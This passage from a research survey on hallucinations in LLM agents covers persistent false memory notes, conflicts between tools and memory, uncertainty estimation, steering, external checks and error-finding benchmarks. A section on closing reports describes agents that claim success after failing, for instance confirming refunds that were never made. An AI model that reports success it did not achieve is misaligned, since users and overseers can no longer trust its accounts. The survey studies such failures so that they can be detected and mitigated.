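An agent can keep a false note even after observing evidence against it. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent whose notes placed it in a bathroom and listed a metal pot as containing an unknown substance. The agent then observed that it was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. Its next update corrected the room but kept the claim about the pot. The claim remained through several more updates, even though the agent kept seeing that the pot was empty. It eventually disappeared from the notes without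 being corrected, and by then the notes listed the wrong room again.

*MemDoctor* (2026) planted errors in the memory of an agent running a small open model and measured the damage. Planted false values were still there at the end of the dialogue in 80 percent of cases, and 97 percent of the wrong answers cited the corrupted record. False values raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 points when another record or a saved image still supported the right answer. A false note is therefore much more dangerous once it has replaced the original information than while that information is still available.

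Correcting the conversation may not be enough either. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) found that errors usually passed between turns more through memory updates than through the conversation, and that repairing the memory worked better than repairing the conversation alone. Repairing both nearly eliminated the error. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes an old error that influences later behaviour from one that the agent writes down again. For example, an agent might wrongly note that the newest backup is always sound, follow that rule for a week, and then repeat it in a new note summarising the week's work. Deleting the first note would then leave the error in the second.

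### Declaring success after failure

The agent's final report can also be false. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 9,876 customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, a test that checks the final state of the database instead of relying on the agent's account. The agents, from eight model families, failed 1,730 tasks. In 616 of those failures (36 percent of failures and about 6 percent of all conversations), the agent claimed success in its closing message, for instance by confirming a refund that was not in the database.

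False claims made up between 13 percent of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model's reasoning tended to explain why an action should have worked without checking whether it had. The rate also varied by domain, from 45 to 48 percent of failures in the airline and retail tasks to 3 percent in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. That check may explain the lower rate, but telecom was the only domain with one, and it differs from the others in many other ways.

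Advani identified these cases by the wording of the agent's closing message together with the failed outcome. This method could mislabel an accurate account of doing the wrong thing as a false report. Human readers agreed with the labels on 91.5 percent of 200 sampled failures, so this probably affects few cases.

### Why neither source can always win

An agent should follow its context when the model's memory is outdated, but not when the document, tool result or note is false. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) tested both cases by giving small open models tool results known to be right or wrong. When the tool was right and the model's memory wrong, the four models trained to follow instructions went with the tool 86 to 93 percent of the time. When the memory was right and the tool wrong, they kept the right answer only 6.5 to 17 percent of the time. These models followed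 the tool almost regardless of whether it was right, so their good results with correct tools owe little to judgement.

Stronger models are less likely to repeat false search results, but they still do so often. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) rewrote real search results to include a plausible false answer that fitted the surrounding text. Across 14 models, when a model could answer a question correctly without searching, it gave the false answer 56 percent of the time after reading the altered results. In a smaller test of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, the figure was 33 to 40 percent. All 14 models in the main test could correctly name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several changed their answer to Albert II after reading the altered results. Some agents questioned a false result in their reasoning,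 and even stated the correct answer, before giving the user the false one.

Telling an agent always to prefer its memory would be no safer. The right policy depends on how often each source is correct, which varies even between models given the same questions. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, when memory and tool disagreed and exactly one was right, the tool was right about 73 percent of the time for GPT-4o but only about 42 percent for Qwen-2.5 72B. Always believing the tool would therefore have helped GPT-4o and hurt Qwen.

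## Methods for reducing hallucination, and where each fails

Liu and colleagues recommend two remedies that don't require retraining the model. One is retrieval, which fetches documents or search results and places them in the context before the model answers. The other is uncertainty estimation combined with abstention, so the agent declines to answer or act when its confidence is too low. Other researchers have tried to make models rely more on their context, and developers can also check an agent's actions from outside the model.

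### Retrieval

Retrieval mainly addresses knowledge conflicts. The agent turns the task into a search query, a search program returns the passages that match it best, and the harness adds them to the context. Before running the delete command, for instance, the agent could fetch the manual page and learn that the command doesn't prompt for confirmation.

The answer then depends on what the passages contain and how well the model reads them. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) notes that a model can ignore, distort or overgeneralise from relevant evidence. If the manual mentions a confirmation prompt for write-protected files, the model might conclude that the prompt always appears. Retrieval would then replace a knowledge conflict with a context conflict.

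The passages can also be missing, outdated or inconsistent, and Alansari and Luqman warn that retrieval may then introduce new errors. They consider retrieval less reliable in fast-changing fields and in languages with few trustworthy sources. Agents may need retrieval most in those same areas, because a model's memory is likely to be poor there too.

In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how web search affects a related task, finding errors they had planted in factual text. Search results helped five Qwen3 models detect, locate and correct the errors, generally more than extended reasoning did. But stronger models gained little, and weaker models with search could still do worse than the best models without it. Without search, the Qwen3 models were 53 to 63 percent accurate on the Chinese passages, compared with 84 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

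A strong model might gain less from search than a weak one. Suppose search results support the right answer to 85 questions out of 100, and two models always follow them. The model that could answer 60 from memory improves to 85, but the one that could answer 90 drops to 85. The stronger model benefits only if it can tell which results to disregard, and the experiments by Yang and colleagues with altered search results suggest that even recent models often can't.

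### Measuring uncertainty

Uncertainty estimation tries to detect when the model lacks a fact, but doesn't supply the fact. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) focuses on "confabulations", wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one.

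Their method samples several answers to the same question (ten in the main experiments) and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group. If p*k* is the share of answers in group *k*, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ*k* p*k* ln p*k*.

Suppose we ask a model ten times what the delete command does. It answers five times that the command asks for confirmation first, three times that it deletes immediately, and twice that it asks only about write-protected files. The entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). Ten different answers would give 2.30 nats, and ten identical ones would give 0. A developer picks a threshold, and the agent abstains or looks for more information when the entropy is above it.

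Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. It scored 0.79 on AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 0.5, and entropy based on exact wording scored 0.69. The models were Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, all several generations old, so the score for a current model could be quite different.

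For longer texts, the method breaks the text into claims, writes questions that each claim would answer, and samples new answers to those questions. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on 150 claims from biographies GPT-4 wrote, and it identified false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was true.

The method can raise false alarms when it groups answers too finely. In one example, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and flagged a correct date. It fails more seriously in the renamed-function example, where the model gives the same wrong answer every time and the entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't help with systematic errors of this kind.

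An agent's output is often a command. Differently worded commands can delete the same folder, and changing one character can make a command delete a different folder, so the grouping has to compare effects as well as words. The samples also share one context, so if a faulty listing shows "ok" beside the broken backup, the model will probably call the backup good in all ten.

In *Towards Mitigation of Hallucination for LLM-Empowered Agents*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a monitor they designed specifically for agents. It sends an agent many sampled queries to find the boundary beyond which its answers become unreliable, and needs no access to the model's internals. They report that it detects hallucinations significantly better than existing methods. But knowing which subjects an agent handles badly wouldn't reveal that it had overlooked one word in an otherwise routine listing.

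Models also seem to express doubt less readily about agents' work than about isolated facts. Qiu and colleagues let the models they tested answer "uncertain". Gemini 3.1 Pro chose that answer 93 percent of the time when given English descriptions of things that don't exist. When judging whether an agent's trajectory contained a hallucination, it chose "uncertain" only about 1 percent of the time, although it misjudged about 27 percent of the English trajectories. The model was reviewing other agents' work, so it might express doubt about its own actions differently.

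### Training a model to express doubt

A scoring rule that penalises wrong answers can encourage abstention during training as well as in tests. A related approach has the model state its confidence *q* along with each answer, and gives it the reward

R = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model has a 30 percent chance of being right, stating 30 percent earns 0.09 on average, while stating 90 percent earns −0.27. The best policy is always to state the true chance *p*, which earns *p*² on average, so the model also has a reason to choose its most probable answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues trained models with this reward in their 2025 paper *Beyond Binary Rewards*, and found that stated confidence became much better calibrated without a loss of accuracy.

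Even when a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated, the developer has to decide how confident it must be before it acts. Of the commands that a calibrated model is 95 percent sure about, one in twenty is wrong. That error rate may be acceptable for a search query but not for deleting the only good backup.

*ERA* (2026) applies similar training to retrieval. Its training signals separate uncertainty from conflict, which a single confidence score would merge. The distinction is useful because an agent that has found no manual should keep looking, while one that has found two contradictory manuals should check which version of the command the server runs.

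*ERA* also describes an earlier method, Divide-Then-Align, which defines the boundaries of what the model knows and what the retrieved documents supply. If the answer lies outside both, the model should abstain. But a false document can make an unanswerable question look answerable.

### Making the model favour its context

When the evidence is already in the context and the model departs from it, fetching more documents may not help. Shi, Han and colleagues proposed a different remedy, context-aware decoding, in their 2023 paper *Trusting Your Evidence*. At each step the model scores every possible next token twice, once with the context *c* and once without it. The method combines the two sets of scores, called logits, and the softmax function converts the result into probabilities:

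p(y*t*) = softmax[(1 + α) logit(y*t* | c, x, y*<t*) − α logit(y*t* | x, y*<t*)].

*x* is the question, y*<t* is the answer so far, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. The model writes as usual at α = 0, and raising α amplifies the context's effect.

Suppose that from memory the model gives "asks first" a probability of 80 percent and "deletes at once" 20 percent. With the manual in its context, it gives each 50 percent. (We treat each answer as a single token.) At α = 1, the formula multiplies each 50 percent by the ratio of the probability with the manual to the probability without it:

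- "asks first": 0.5 × (0.5/0.8) = 0.3125
- "deletes at once": 0.5 × (0.5/0.2) = 1.25

The two answers were tied before the method was applied. After rescaling so that their probabilities sum to one, the manual's answer, "deletes at once", has 80 percent and "asks first" has 20 percent.

But if the manual is wrong and the model's memory is right, the same arithmetic gives the false answer an 80 percent probability, because the formula doesn't account for whether the context is true. It would tend to strengthen the influence of a faulty listing, because the model has no memory of this particular server. An agent's context also includes its own notes, so a developer who applied the formula to the whole context would also amplify an unchecked note such as "newer backup verified".

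It might be safer to intervene only when memory and context disagree. *That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025) studied whether a model's internal activity reveals such cases. The researchers asked Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to write short Python programs, then told them that a function or operator they had used no longer existed. The models kept using it in the great majority of cases.

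Bae and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict which source an answer would follow, using the model's internal activations as it produced the first token of the answer. Probes worked well on the kind of task they were trained on, but when they were trained on factual questions and tested on code, accuracy was mostly near 50 percent, no better than guessing. The best result was 80.65 percent, at certain layers of the largest model. This is some evidence that larger models represent conflict in a general way, but a developer would need to know in advance which layer to use.

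Bae and colleagues then tried steering, which changes the model's activations while it is writing. They calculated the average difference between the activations on prompts with and without a conflict, and kept only the part along the probe's direction. Adding this vector was meant to push the model towards its memory, and subtracting it towards the context. They counted steering as a success when it made the model use the desired source where it otherwise wouldn't have.

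Steering towards memory succeeded 0 to 41 percent of the time, and steering towards the context succeeded 1 to 24 percent of the time. With the probe trained on factual questions, steering the largest model's code succeeded 12.6 percent of the time overall. In the abstract, this figure is an improvement over a random baseline, but in the results table it is the success rate itself. These rates are too low for an agent to depend on, though the models are small and old, and steering might work better on others.

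Better steering toward the notice about the removed function would still do harm when the notice is false, so someone would have to choose which source to steer the model toward. The probe can't determine this because it predicts which source the model will use, not which one is right.

### Checks outside the model

A program can check an agent's tool call or the state of the server without relying on the model's judgement. The simplest check compares the call with a list of permitted tools and parameters. It would stop an agent that invented a "preview only" setting, because the harness would reject the unknown parameter before the backup service could ignore it. It wouldn't stop a correctly written command that deletes the wrong folder. Qiu and colleagues similarly argue that hallucinations which pass format checks can be particularly risky because the agent carries on.

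For the backups, a much stronger check is to restore the newer one to a spare machine and see whether it works. This catches the error whether the agent overlooked "failed", believed a false "ok" or relied on its own mistaken note. The test has to come before the deletion, because afterwards it could only expose a false report of success, unless the server keeps deleted files for a while, as Dropbox did with William Baude's lecture notes.

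A confirmation step can also prevent the deletion if the user sees the right information. If the agent writes the request, it may ask, "Delete the old backup? The newer one is verified," and a reasonable user would agree. The harness should instead show the exact files and the result of the restore test. It should also ask only about actions that are hard to reverse, since users who see dozens of requests a day may start approving them without reading them.

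Putting such rules in the agent's instructions is not enough. *KC-Bench* tested nine models on 238 simulated tasks. In the retail tasks, the instructions required the agent to obtain a matching email address, name and ZIP code from the customer before disclosing or changing anything. The simulated customer then gave a real email address with somebody else's name. Pass rates ranged from 12 to 73 percent across the models. To pass, an agent had to explicitly notice the mismatch as well as protect the data, so some of the failures may have been harmless.

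Success on one kind of conflict also did not reliably predict success on another. Gemini 3 Flash passed 80 percent of the personal-assistant tasks, where it had to recognise that a contact record was out of date, but only 7 percent of the tasks in which the user stated a false fact. In one of these, a user who believed that sushi came from Korea asked for the import tariff on it based on its country of origin, and most of the agents calculated the tariff for Korea.

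*KC-Bench* argues that deployed systems should enforce identity and permission checks in software, regardless of the model's reasoning. In the backup case, the server could refuse to delete any backup until another had passed a restore test. Such a rule works only if it covers every way of deleting the files and tests the right thing. The false "ok" in the listing also came from a check. A rule that allowed changes only inside the test folder could likewise have failed to prevent the deletion of the 48,000 files, if it had treated the linked folder as part of the test copy.

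### Using models to find errors in trajectories

Many tasks, such as writing a research report, can't be checked with a test of the final state the way a backup can be checked by restoring it. Developers can instead use a second model to check the trajectory for hallucinations.

HaluCheck, Qiu and colleagues' benchmark, measures how well this works. They took records of real agents, planted an error in one turn and rewrote the later turns to fit. The error was an unsupported premise in the plan, a wrong tool call or a misreading of a tool's result. Fourteen models then judged whether each record contained a hallucination. The table gives the accuracy of four of the models, counting each answer of "uncertain" as half correct.

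| Model | Factual text, English | Agent trajectories, English | Agent trajectories, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.87% | 72.28% | 64.55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.33% | 72.36% | 50.45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.10% | 65.80% | 50.00% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.80% | 52.80% | 49.85% |

The scores of 72.36 percent in English and 64.55 percent in Chinese were the highest of any model on trajectories. Most of the Chinese scores were close to the 50 percent expected from random guessing. Faulty test items may explain a little of the difference between the languages, since human reviewers judged 92 percent of a sample of the English planted errors valid but only 84 percent of the Chinese ones.

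When errors are uncommon, most warnings from a reviewer with 72 percent accuracy can be false. Suppose the reviewer is right 72 percent of the time about both good and bad trajectories, and 6 percent of trajectories are bad, roughly the share of Advani's customer-service conversations that ended in a false claim of success. Out of 1,000 trajectories, the reviewer would catch about 43 of the 60 bad ones and wrongly flag about 263 good ones, so only about one warning in seven would be correct.

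Extended reasoning helped the Qwen3 models find errors in factual text, but it also made them less likely to answer "uncertain" when asked about things that don't exist. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, training them further on 5,000 pairs of correct and altered examples. The models improved on HaluCheck and on Chinese text from another source, but became worse at judging English text and agent trajectories from other sources. They may have learned to recognise the way HaluCheck plants errors, which would help little with errors that agents make on their own.

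Qiu and colleagues found that models that did well on HaluCheck also tended to do well at finding natural hallucinations. This supports using HaluCheck to compare models, but the percentages could be different in practice.

In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used errors that agents had actually made. They collected 693 trajectories from seven agent systems, including 443 that ended in a wrong answer. They then asked 13 models to find the step where the error began, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have led to the right result. In the backup case, this might be the step where the agent misread the listing, several steps before it ran the delete command. Correcting only the command would then leave the misreading in place.

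Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but it found the right step only 41.1 percent of the time, compared with 8.7 percent for random guessing. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40.3 percent on trajectories of up to five steps to 23.9 percent on those with eleven or more. On HaluCheck, where the errors were planted, Gemini 3.1 Pro found the first wrong step in 76 percent of English cases, counting only trajectories it had already correctly flagged.

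*AgentHallu* is also difficult by design, because it excludes every trajectory on which four models agreed about both the verdict and the responsible step. Human annotators initially agreed on the step in about 78 percent of cases, so the task isn't easy for people either. The tested models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

Errors in tool use were the hardest to trace. These include calling the wrong tool, omitting a necessary call and giving a tool the wrong arguments, such as the wrong folder name. The five proprietary models found the responsible step in 11.6 percent of these cases on average, compared with 54.9 percent for reasoning errors.
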